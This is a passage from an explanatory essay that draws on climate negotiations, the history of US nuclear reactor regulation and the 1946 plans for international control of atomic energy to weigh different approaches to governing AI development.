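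According to the executive summary of UNEP's 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current level raise peak warming by around 0.1°C, or about 0.02°C per year. The delay from a single failed conference therefore adds little warming, which helps explain why governments can tolerate so many of them.

But the delays have accumulated, and UNEP concluded in October 2026 that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C by more than a tenth of a degree. In the best case it still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century. People would then have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air to bring the temperature back down by 2100, and UNEP is unsure that they could. This fits Collingridge's argument that control becomes harder the longer people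 wait. The required emissions cuts have also grown. From 2019, countries would have had to cut emissions by 5.0% a year to keep close to 1.5°C. They now have to cut them by 5.7% a year just to limit the overshoot.

Over the same period, solar power became cheap. Second Thoughts says a solar panel cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, but gives no source. Firmer figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency, which begin later, show that the average cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. Engineers and manufacturers brought the price down largely by making more panels. Each doubling of total installed capacity has historically cut panel prices by about a fifth.

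In the hypothetical example, no country would cut emissions alone at a cost of 1. If cheaper equipment brought the cost below 0.05, each country would gain from cutting even if all the others did nothing, and free-riding would no longer be an obstacle. Much of the world is approaching that point for electricity, though not for cement or aviation.

### How much of the improvement the agreements earned

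Projected warming has fallen since 2015, but sources differ on how far. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, defended consensus by saying that the Paris Agreement had helped to lower projected end-of-century warming from almost 5°C to 2.6°C. Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, which reprints a text on UNEP's 2025 report, puts the projection at the time of Paris at 3 to 3.5°C. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives an independent group's estimates.

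| Projection for 2100 | Warming |
|---|---|
| Before Paris, as Stiell cites it | Almost 5°C |
| At the time of Paris, in the text on UNEP's 2025 report | 3 to 3.5°C |
| 2026, current policies, Climate Action Tracker | 2.7°C |
| 2026, current policies, UNEP | 2.8°C |
| 2026, pledges fulfilled, UNEP | 2.6°C |
| 2026, pledges and net-zero targets fulfilled, UNEP | 2.1°C |

Stiell's figures imply that projected warming has fallen by about 2.4 degrees. UNEP's range at the time of Paris and its estimate for current policies imply a fall of between 0.2 and 0.7 degrees. Stiell's higher starting figure probably describes a bad case rather than the expected one, since e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, a reposted news article, says scientists in 2015 thought warming could reach "as much as" 5°C. Stiell's end figure also assumes that countries keep their pledges, which they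 may not do. The smaller fall is therefore the safer estimate. Climate Action Tracker adds that little of the improvement is recent, because government action has essentially stalled for five years.

Even the smaller fall is not all due to the treaties. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP gives Paris a key role in lowering the projections and encouraging renewable energy. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, says more modestly that the agreement "helped steer countries’ policies and public expectations". A pledge can plausibly do this without legal force, by giving ministers something to cite and investors a reason to expect stricter rules.

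The evidence for technology's effect is more direct. GeekWeek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026) reports that clean power capacity has grown three times as fast since 2015 as forecasters assumed, and that falling costs sped up solar the most. If the Paris agreement had been the main cause, forecasters who knew about it should have predicted more of this growth. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% in 2026. It attributes the fall to solar and wind power and to the conflict with Iran, which disrupted energy supplies. The researchers warn that clean energy is not yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline.

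National policy links the climate talks to cheaper solar power. Germany began guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity in 2000, before the Kyoto Protocol took effect, and Chinese manufacturers later built factories on an enormous scale, partly to supply subsidised markets abroad. These decisions did more to make panels cheap than any treaty clause, but European governments made some of them while trying to meet international commitments. Nobody can say exactly how much the climate talks contributed to the fall in solar prices. UNEP finds that climate policies have measurably reduced emissions. Over the past decade, annual emissions fell by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes in 63 countries and rose by 7.2 billion tonnes in the other 124.

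### What the climate record offers each view of AI

Supporters of setting rules first can point out that governments deliberated for decades while companies built coal plants, and that the warming from that period will be very hard to reverse. The dangers were known well before most of the damage was done, so better foresight alone would not have prevented it. Countries began negotiating on climate before scientists fully agreed, and Perlo thinks they should do the same for AI by drafting binding agreements now, so that a text is ready if severe risks emerge.

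If governments had frozen fossil fuel use in 1979 until there was a strong scientific consensus, the freeze would have lasted until about 2001, by Perlo's dating. If they had waited for an agreement on each country's cuts, the freeze would still be in place. Billions of people in poorer countries would have gone without much of the electricity and industry they gained in those years. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets a scientific condition and a public one, and the climate case suggests that the scientific one would be met first.

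The consensus rule also favours those who prefer the status quo. Oil-exporting countries can accept a failed climate conference because emissions continue. If imposing a halt on AI required consensus, companies and countries that wanted to keep building would have the same advantage. If lifting the halt also required consensus, the advantage would then pass to anyone who wanted AI never to be built, or who was behind and hoped to catch up. Drafters of an AI treaty should therefore consider what happens when the parties can't agree as carefully as they consider the conditions. A halt with an expiry date, like the one proposed for cloning, would at least prevent a deadlock from becoming permanent.

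The best news about global warming came from building things, which supports deliberating alongside development. People could learn how to make solar panels 90% cheaper only by making them. The Second Thoughts essay concludes that technical progress makes new policies possible, and that AI safety advocates should patiently build organisations and public support. But solar panels are a remedy for global warming, whereas a more capable AI model may be the hazard itself. The essay admits that safe AI is unlikely ever to become cheaper than unsafe AI, so market forces may not solve the problem as they have begun to do for electricity. Its advice to be patient also assumed that the really serious risks were some way off, but three years later Amodei feared that they were close.

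Because warming is gradual, deliberating alongside development was less dangerous than it might have been. Each year of delay does fairly predictable damage, and governments can still act after a failed conference. Second Thoughts expects AI to move faster, perhaps with a sudden leap in capability, and considers human extinction possible from AI but not plausible from climate change. If so, a single year of failed talks about AI could do far more harm than 0.02°C of warming does.

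Kyoto is the closest precedent for the paced view, because it let industrialised countries keep emitting but capped how much. Governments could measure emissions reasonably well, which nobody can yet do for AI capabilities, but they still had trouble because a cap has to be divided among countries. Amodei's waiting period avoids this problem, because every company at the frontier would wait for the same length of time. A cap on computing power or on the capability of each country's models would bring the problem back. China would have as much reason to ask why it should stop behind the United States as it had in 1997 to ask why it should stop burning coal.

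## Nuclear power: safety rules written while reactors were built

Nuclear power shows how deliberation alongside development works when a government can act without other countries' agreement, since each government can license its own reactors. The United States, whose record is particularly well documented, wrote most of its reactor safety rules while companies were already building and running plants. For twenty years, the agency responsible for those rules also had to promote the industry.

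### Permission to build before the safety questions were settled

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a virtual government monopoly and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to manage it, mainly for weapons. A second Act opened the technology to private companies in 1954. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000) gives national prestige as a main motive, along with the fear of losing what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. Few people expected an electricity shortage soon. Walker was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. The AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold the industry back, which the NRC's *History* calls "a difficult goal to achieve".

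The AEC could not have written complete standards in 1954. Engineers were still trying out several kinds of reactor, and they did not know how well steel would last inside one or how to limit radiation exposure after a large accident. Congress therefore divided licensing into two steps. A company first applied for a construction permit, which required only "reasonable assurance" that it could run the plant without undue risk. After building the plant, it applied for an operating licence and had to show that the plant fully met the safety requirements. Officials knew that people could reasonably object to starting construction before every safety problem was resolved, but they saw no other way to develop the technology quickly.

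The AEC tested this arrangement in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor, a fast breeder, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Its outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC kept the report from the governor of Michigan and granted the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". One commissioner in the majority explained that waiting for proper assurance "might delay a very important program".

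Trade unions challenged the permit, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld it. Justice William Douglas dissented with an argument similar to Collingridge's. He said that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side when it applied for the operating licence. The plant, Fermi 1, got its licence. In October 1966 a loose metal plate, which the builders had added late as a safety measure, blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The accident released no significant radiation outside the plant and hurt nobody.

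The quarrel over the permit led Congress to reform licensing in 1957. The reform gave the expert committee a permanent legal basis, made its reports on licence applications public, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because they came in the same bill as the Price-Anderson Act, which the industry badly wanted.

That Act dealt with insurance. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could buy, but too little for a serious accident. One manufacturer said it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless Congress provided more. Congress added $500 million of government cover and limited total liability for an accident to the combined $560 million. Walker calls the $500 million rather arbitrary, since nobody could reliably estimate the possible damage. An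 AEC study that year put worst-case property damage at up to $7 billion, more than twelve times the limit. Congress could vote more money after an accident, but victims had no guarantee that it would.

The insurers' caution was a sign that the risk was still unknown, and the Act let companies build reactors without resolving that uncertainty. Congress meant the arrangement to apply to licences issued over ten years, but has extended it repeatedly, most recently in 2024 to the end of 2065. Reactor owners now finance most of the cover themselves, however.

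### Orders that outran experience

By 1962 the United States had six sizeable power reactors operating. With so few, regulators could have learned a good deal from each plant before approving many larger ones, but competition between manufacturers brought in orders too quickly for that. In 1963 General Electric offered a New Jersey utility a complete plant, Oyster Creek, at a fixed price of $66 million, expecting to lose money but create a market. Westinghouse made similar offers. Utilities ordered 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967.

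The new reactors were also much larger. Designs grew from 500 to 1,000 megawatts when engineers had operating experience only with units of about 200 megawatts or less. The AEC had issued 38 construction permits for units larger than the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant before that plant started up in 1969. Most of the next plants were already under construction by the time builders could learn from the earlier ones, contrary to what a defender of gradual release would expect. The regulators were also overloaded. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%.

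Larger reactors created a new danger. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and can melt if the reactor loses its cooling water. Engineers trusted the containment building, the strong outer shell, to hold the radioactive material if the fuel melted in a small plant. In 1966 the expert committee pressed the AEC to examine whether molten fuel from a large reactor might break through, and a task force confirmed the following year that it might. Public safety now depended much more on the emergency cooling system, which pumps in water after a leak, and almost nobody had tested one under realistic conditions.

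The AEC had been planning a test reactor for this purpose since the early 1960s but diverted money from the project to fast breeders. In 1970 and 1971, researchers ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core that was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a real reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a power plant in many ways, so the result proved little about real reactors, but nobody had predicted the failure.

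The AEC tried to keep the news from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It hurried out interim rules in June 1971, and when critics attacked them, it held hearings that lasted 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rule made some small but important changes. The large test reactor did not run its first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel until December 1978, when the emergency cooling worked better than the models had predicted. The AEC's engineers had been broadly right about the technology, but they could have found this out years earlier, before utilities ordered most of the plants that depended on it.

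The episode strengthened the case for separating promotion from regulation. Congressional staff had considered this in the 1950s and rejected it, partly because there were too few qualified people for a purely regulatory agency. Congress split the AEC in 1974, and the NRC opened in January 1975, more than twenty years after the 1954 Act. President Nixon had asked for a new agency partly because he hoped it would license plants faster during the oil crisis.

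### What it costs to change a half-built plant

Two-step licensing let regulators apply what they learned to plants already under construction. It also meant a company could start building under one set of rules and need a licence under another. Engineers then had to redesign pipes, cables or supports, and sometimes tear out finished work, while the company paid interest on a plant that was not yet earning money.

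Shoreham, on Long Island, is the extreme case. It received its construction permit in 1973. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC required evacuation plans for the ten miles around every plant, including those under construction. New York's governor said that nobody could evacuate Long Island and refused to take part in the planning. The utility had spent more than $5 billion on the plant when it agreed not to operate it. Douglas had feared that a finished reactor would always get its licence, but Shoreham was an exception.

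Researchers disagree about how much of the general rise in costs regulation explains. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built. It compares "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant had been built in a single night. For American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident, these costs rose by about 23% a year after inflation. Costs rose much more slowly in several other countries and fell in South Korea. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. The steep American rise before 1979 also means that the rules written after the accident cannot have been the only cause.

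Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) objected in a reply that overnight costs leave out the cost of delay, and they questioned Korean figures that nobody had independently audited. The first objection matters here because rule changes do much of their damage by delaying construction. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $5 billion, which its owner borrows in equal yearly instalments at 8% interest. The owner owes about $5.9 billion at the end if building takes 5 years, and about $7.9 billion if it takes 12.

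*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) broke the cost of American plants into components and traced which ones had changed. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Bernard Cohen, a physicist who favoured nuclear power, gave regulation far more of the blame. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he estimated that increasingly strict requirements had quadrupled the cost of a plant after inflation.

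The two accounts overlap because regulation caused some of the supervision and low productivity. Inspectors needed records of every weld, and crews stood idle while engineers revised drawings. Any single percentage for regulation's share is therefore doubtful. A later change in licensing suggests that stable rules would not have been enough. From 1989 the NRC offered a single licence for building and operating a plant, so that companies could settle the design in advance. Georgia's Vogtle plant received such licences for two reactors in 2012. The reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost around $35 billion, compared with an early estimate of $14 billion.

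### Accidents that produced agreement

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and reduced it to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and by one estimate about 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor.

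Regulators had spent years arguing about a sudden break in a large pipe, but the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small fault. It became serious because a valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency water. The same two things had happened at an Ohio plant in 1977, so experience with running reactors had already produced a warning, but the industry had no reliable system for spreading it.

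The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980, and did not grant a full-power licence until that August. It rewrote its requirements for operator training and control rooms, created an office to analyse faults across all plants, and placed at least two resident inspectors at each site. Amodei wants evaluators embedded at AI companies in a similar way.

The utilities responded even faster, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. The institute sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect and grade each one. The utilities had a strong motive, because an accident at any plant could have closed them all. The sociologist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. The institute keeps its grades from the public but shows them to other utilities' chief executives, and insurers take them into account. American reactors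 ran at under 60% of their potential output around 1980 and at about 90% twenty years later. Inspection was one of several causes, but the improvement is evidence that careful operation can pay for itself.

Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had a much worse accident on 26 April 1986. During a test, operators switched off safety systems and lost control of a reactor that had no containment building like those at American plants. The reactor exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. In certain conditions its control rods, which were meant to slow the reaction, briefly sped it up. Soviet specialists had observed this at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was. Deliberating about safety while reactors were in use could not work when the people running them did not have the findings.

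The Soviet government announced the accident almost three days later, after a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. Governments then agreed unusually quickly on a convention that requires countries to notify others of an accident whose radiation may cross borders. They adopted it at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear organisation, on 26 September 1986, and it entered into force a month later. They did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how countries must run their plants, until June 1994. It reflects many governments' view that reactor safety was a national matter. Members must keep the regulator separate from promoters of nuclear energy and submit reports for other members to review, but the treaty sets no numerical standards and no penalty for bad performance.

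| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | Separate US safety regulator, January 1975 | 20 years |
| US experts' alarm about core melting, 1966 | Final emergency cooling rule, end of 1973 | 7 years |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Industry's own inspection body, December 1979 | 9 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on early notification, September 1986 | 5 months |
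| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety adopted, June 1994 | 8 years |
| Same | Convention on Nuclear Safety in force, October 1996 | 10 years |

Accidents shortened deliberation where people already knew what to do and the new duty was easy to meet, such as notifying a neighbouring country of an accident. Accidents helped much less with the harder question of what standard every country should meet. The climate treaties show a similar pattern.

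### How safe is safe enough

For most of this period, neither the NRC nor its predecessor had stated how much risk a reactor may impose. The chairman of the expert committee told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment". In 1975 a study led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen calculated the probability of accidents by tracing the chains of failures that could cause them. It put the risk far below that of fires, dam failures or air crashes. Critics said it had missed some possible chains, and the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident.

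The NRC adopted safety goals in August 1986, almost 29 years after the country's first full-scale nuclear power plant started up. It had published a draft in 1982 and tried the goals out for two years. The first goal was that, for someone living near a plant, the chance of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the chance of dying in all other accidents. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million. The second goal applied the same 0.1% to deaths from cancer.

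Engineers cannot easily design to a number of deaths, so in 1990 the NRC endorsed a benchmark of serious damage to a reactor's core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. At that rate, a plant that runs for 40 years would have a 0.4% chance of such an accident. But a country with a hundred reactors accumulates 10,000 reactor-years in a century, so it would average one damaged core every hundred years. The chance of at least one in 40 years would be 1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 33%.

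| Fleet | Average time between damaged cores | Chance of at least one in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 reactors at the benchmark | 100 years | 33% |
| 400 reactors at the benchmark | 25 years | 80% |
| 100 reactors, each ten times safer | 1,000 years | 4% |

A country that quadruples its number of reactors has to cut each reactor's accident rate to a quarter to keep accidents as rare as before. Similarly, a failure rate that is tolerable for one AI system may not be tolerable when millions of copies are running.

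Core damage does not always harm the public, as Three Mile Island showed. If containment fails in one out of ten such accidents, a hundred reactors at the benchmark would have a large release about once in a thousand years. The world's record so far is worse than the benchmark. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five large ones have melted down, or one in about 4,000 reactor-years. One was at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. This record is only a rough check on the calculations, because the count is small, three of the five meltdowns were part of a single accident, and most of the reactors were outside the NRC's authority.

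If people had insisted in 1954 on agreeing how safe reactors needed to be before building any, they might have waited until 1986. The wait might have been much shorter, since regulators did little work on the question until accidents and public opposition forced them to. But Rasmussen's methods relied partly on records of how often valves, pumps and people fail, some of which came from running plants.

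### A regulator under orders to hurry

In the 2020s American politicians of both parties came to think that the NRC was too slow. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required it to license reactors more efficiently. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Act requires the NRC to finish public licensing hearings within two years of accepting an application. On 23 May 2025 President Trump went further with an executive order, described in POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). The order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and 12 months for an application to keep operating an existing one. It also gave the agency 18 months to rewrite its regulations. The order aims to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050.

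In 1970 the AEC took about eighteen months to process a construction permit, and one utility executive compared the experience to the Spanish Inquisition. Approvals have since taken several years. The White House argued in the order that the government had authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but that only two had entered commercial operation since. The count of two includes only reactors authorised after 1978. Walker records that the NRC gave full-power licences to more than forty others in the 1980s, most of them with permits from the mid-1970s. American utilities had also stopped ordering reactors in 1978, a year before Three Mile Island, as electricity demand grew more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing became expensive.

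The NRC has issued a good many rules since the order.

| Date | Rule | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Part 53 | A licensing route for any type of reactor |
| April 2026 | Mandatory hearings | More flexibility in how the NRC conducts them |
| October 2026 | Designs tested by government | Applicants may reuse data from Energy and War department reactors |
| November 2026 | Contested hearings | Time limits of 18, 12 or 6 months |
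| November 2026 | Expert committee | Fewer duties from February 2027, unless significant objections arrive |
| Expected early 2027 | Microreactors, radiation limits, reactor licensing | The main part of the rewrite |

Congress had already asked for Part 53 in a 2019 law, so the rule was not strictly a product of the order. The NRC finished it almost two years early, but seven years after that law. Part 53 fills a gap in the older rules, which assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water. Companies with other designs had to request exemptions. This governance lag put new technology at a disadvantage, including designs that might be safer.

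The other main rules missed the deadline of 23 November 2026. In March NRC officials had said they were on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the final reactor licensing rule for 26 February 2027. If the NRC keeps to that date, the rule will have taken 21 months, even though the president wanted speed, Congress broadly agreed and the agency had regulated the technology for half a century. This is a reason to doubt that a new AI regulator could write good rules during a six-month pause.

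The public had about six weeks to comment on the proposed reactor licensing rule, compared with a year and a half of hearings on emergency cooling in the 1970s. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance supports the reforms, but in June it asked the commissioners to hold a public meeting on them, according to a reply from the NRC (2026).

### Whether speed is costing safety

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the agency will take longer over an application if safety requires it, and told Reuters that "we will not issue a decision if it's not safe" (Murphy 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). Supporters of reform also say the old process spent effort on the wrong questions. At the signing of the order, the head of Constellation, the largest American reactor operator, complained of having to answer "silly questions, not the important ones" (NBC Los Angeles, *Trump signs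 orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*).

Critics worry most about the regulator's independence and staff. The White House now reviews significant NRC rules, which it did not do before 2025, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker for Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says the president's orders have compromised the agency's political independence. Nieh denies this. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency is losing an unusual number of people and may have to cut nearly 200 more posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". Short deadlines are more dangerous when staff are inexperienced,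 as the AEC found in the 1960s, when its work grew much faster than its qualified staff.

Several of the new measures narrow the reforms of 1957, including one that affects the expert committee that had doubted the reactor near Detroit. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It will lose its regular review of the NRC's safety research and its right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. It would probably still notice a problem like the melting of large cores, which arose from new designs. But in the 1960s it also complained, correctly, that the AEC was underfunding safety research, and it would have fewer occasions to do so now.

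Keith's *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives has also voted to drop the compulsory hearing for certain licences when no affected party requests one. When someone does object, the hearing may start before the NRC's staff have finished their technical review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). This saves time, but objectors may have to argue before they have seen the complete analysis. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC dropped some proposals after public comment, including one to restrict representation by non-lawyers.

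In the order, Trump also told the NRC to reconsider two principles behind its radiation limits. Regulators have long assumed that even a tiny dose adds a proportionate risk of cancer, and have required plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a phrase that Part 53 already omits (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). Scientists have argued about low doses since at least the 1950s without settling the matter, because any effect is too small to pick out easily among ordinary cancers. More deliberation may not settle it soon, so regulators have to choose a limit anyway.

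Nobody yet knows whether the faster process is less safe. No new commercial reactor has run under the revised rules for long enough to provide evidence, and severe accidents are so rare that a fleet could become several times more dangerous and still go decades without one. TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, the first commercial advanced reactor to receive a construction permit in decades, is using the old two-step route and still needs an operating licence. Like Fermi 1, it is a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium.

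### Rules that came late, and rules that became heavy

On one reading of this history, rules arrived too late to prevent accidents. The AEC approved large reactors before it had tested their emergency cooling. Operators at Three Mile Island had not been taught a lesson already available from another plant. Soviet officials concealed a known defect. In each case somebody had information that could have reduced the danger, so the failures lay as much in sharing and acting on knowledge as in acquiring it.

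The other reading is that safety rules became so burdensome that they held back one of the safest sources of energy. Hannah Ritchie's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, published by Our World in Data, compares deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity 100,000 American homes use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
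| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

Nuclear power's death rate depends on how many people Chernobyl killed. Ritchie counts 433 deaths there and 2,314 at Fukushima, nearly all of the latter from the stress of evacuation, and divides the total by about 97,000 terawatt-hours of electricity. The World Health Organization's estimate of 4,000 eventual cancer deaths among the groups most exposed to Chernobyl would raise the rate to 0.07 deaths per terawatt-hour. A critical estimate of 60,000 worldwide would raise it to about 0.64, and coal would still be almost forty times as deadly. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) calculated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, assuming that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied the electricity.

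These figures show that delaying nuclear power also led to deaths, as Sunstein's criticism of precaution would predict. They do not show how many deaths the rules caused, because weak demand and bad construction management also stopped plants. They also do not show that lighter rules would have been as safe, because the low death rate comes from plants that mostly operated under strict rules. Some requirements do look excessive. In 1968 most American plants released less than 3% of the radioactivity the AEC allowed in liquids and less than 1% of what it allowed in gases, but in 1971 the AEC proposed cutting the limits about a hundredfold, partly to reassure the public.

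Both readings can be right, and the rules' lateness helps to explain how burdensome they were. Extra cooling or thicker walls cost far less to add to a drawing than to a half-built plant, and an agency that has hidden a worrying test has to offer the public more to regain its trust. Supporters of deliberating alongside development therefore have a reason to want some binding standards early, as Reuel and Undheim do for AI.

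Under the paced view, regulators in the 1960s would have issued no permits for 1,000-megawatt reactors until a 500-megawatt one had run and somebody had tested the emergency cooling. Utilities ordered Oyster Creek in 1963 and it started in 1969, so the first condition would have taken about six years. Coal plants would have supplied much of the missing electricity, at the death rate in the table. Amodei's waiting period can be much shorter, because developers can run an AI model as soon as they have trained it. The second condition is a more worrying precedent for AI. The test reactor took well over a decade because the agency that needed the results kept spending the money on building something else.

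## Nuclear questions that waited for agreement: international control, waste and public votes

The United States could license its own reactors without asking any other country, but it could not control nuclear weapons elsewhere alone. In 1946, while it was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed putting the dangerous parts of the technology under international control before others acquired them. Later, several governments tried to get agreement before they buried nuclear waste, or before they used nuclear power at all.

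### What the plans of 1946 would have controlled

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission of twelve countries, including the Soviet Union, to propose how the world should control atomic energy. Dean Acheson of the US State Department chaired a committee on the American position. Its expert advisers, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal, included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In March they finished what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

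The advisers did not think inspection would be enough. Most of the steps towards a nuclear power station are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector visiting a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. So the report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could keep research laboratories and power stations, using "denatured" fuel that experts wrongly believed nobody could turn into a weapon. If anyone else ran a dangerous plant, that alone would show they were breaking the rules. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would have them all if the agreement collapsed.

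President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how he made the plan tougher and friendlier to business. Private companies could keep mining and refining under licence. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto.

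Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), warns that "the bomb does not wait upon debate". Baruch was talking about punishing violators, not about stopping development until the debate was over. He feared that a country could seize one of the authority's plants and have a bomb within twelve months, while the Security Council was still discussing what to do. Critics such as Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace replied that the Security Council veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Council's permission.

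### Which step came first

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal with the steps in the opposite order.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the authority and survey the world's uranium and thorium | Ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Disposed of once controls work, with no date | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
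| Inspection | Inspectors have free access wherever they need it | A control system follows the ban |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws; the Security Council veto remains |

Each plan's order of steps left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States kept making bombs. If the Americans had then walked out, they would have lost little and learned which sites to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have scrapped its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home, and its advisers thought only the bomb balanced the much larger Soviet forces. Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until nobody else could arm.

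Negotiators can sometimes solve such a problem by breaking an exchange into small simultaneous steps. A country can scrap bombs ten at a time and stop if the other side cheats. But once a country has shared a map of its uranium mines, it can't take it back, and even part of the map may be enough for the other side to plan an attack.

The objection to a ban without inspection proved sound for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited them but included no inspection system. The Soviet Union secretly went on developing them until defectors exposed it, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

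The UN commission's scientists reported in autumn 1946 that they saw no technical reason why effective control should be impossible; the obstacle was political. On 30 December ten members approved a report based largely on the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to a cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), Gromyko was still insisting that prohibition come first, and the Australians had told the meeting that he was in effect abandoning six months' work. The report went to the Security Council, which could not agree on it and sent it back.

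Diplomats kept negotiating for almost three more years. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, cites the view that the talks went on "because world opinion would not let them stop". In November 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, according to a chronology archived by ICAAD, a human-rights organisation. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union voted against the plan.

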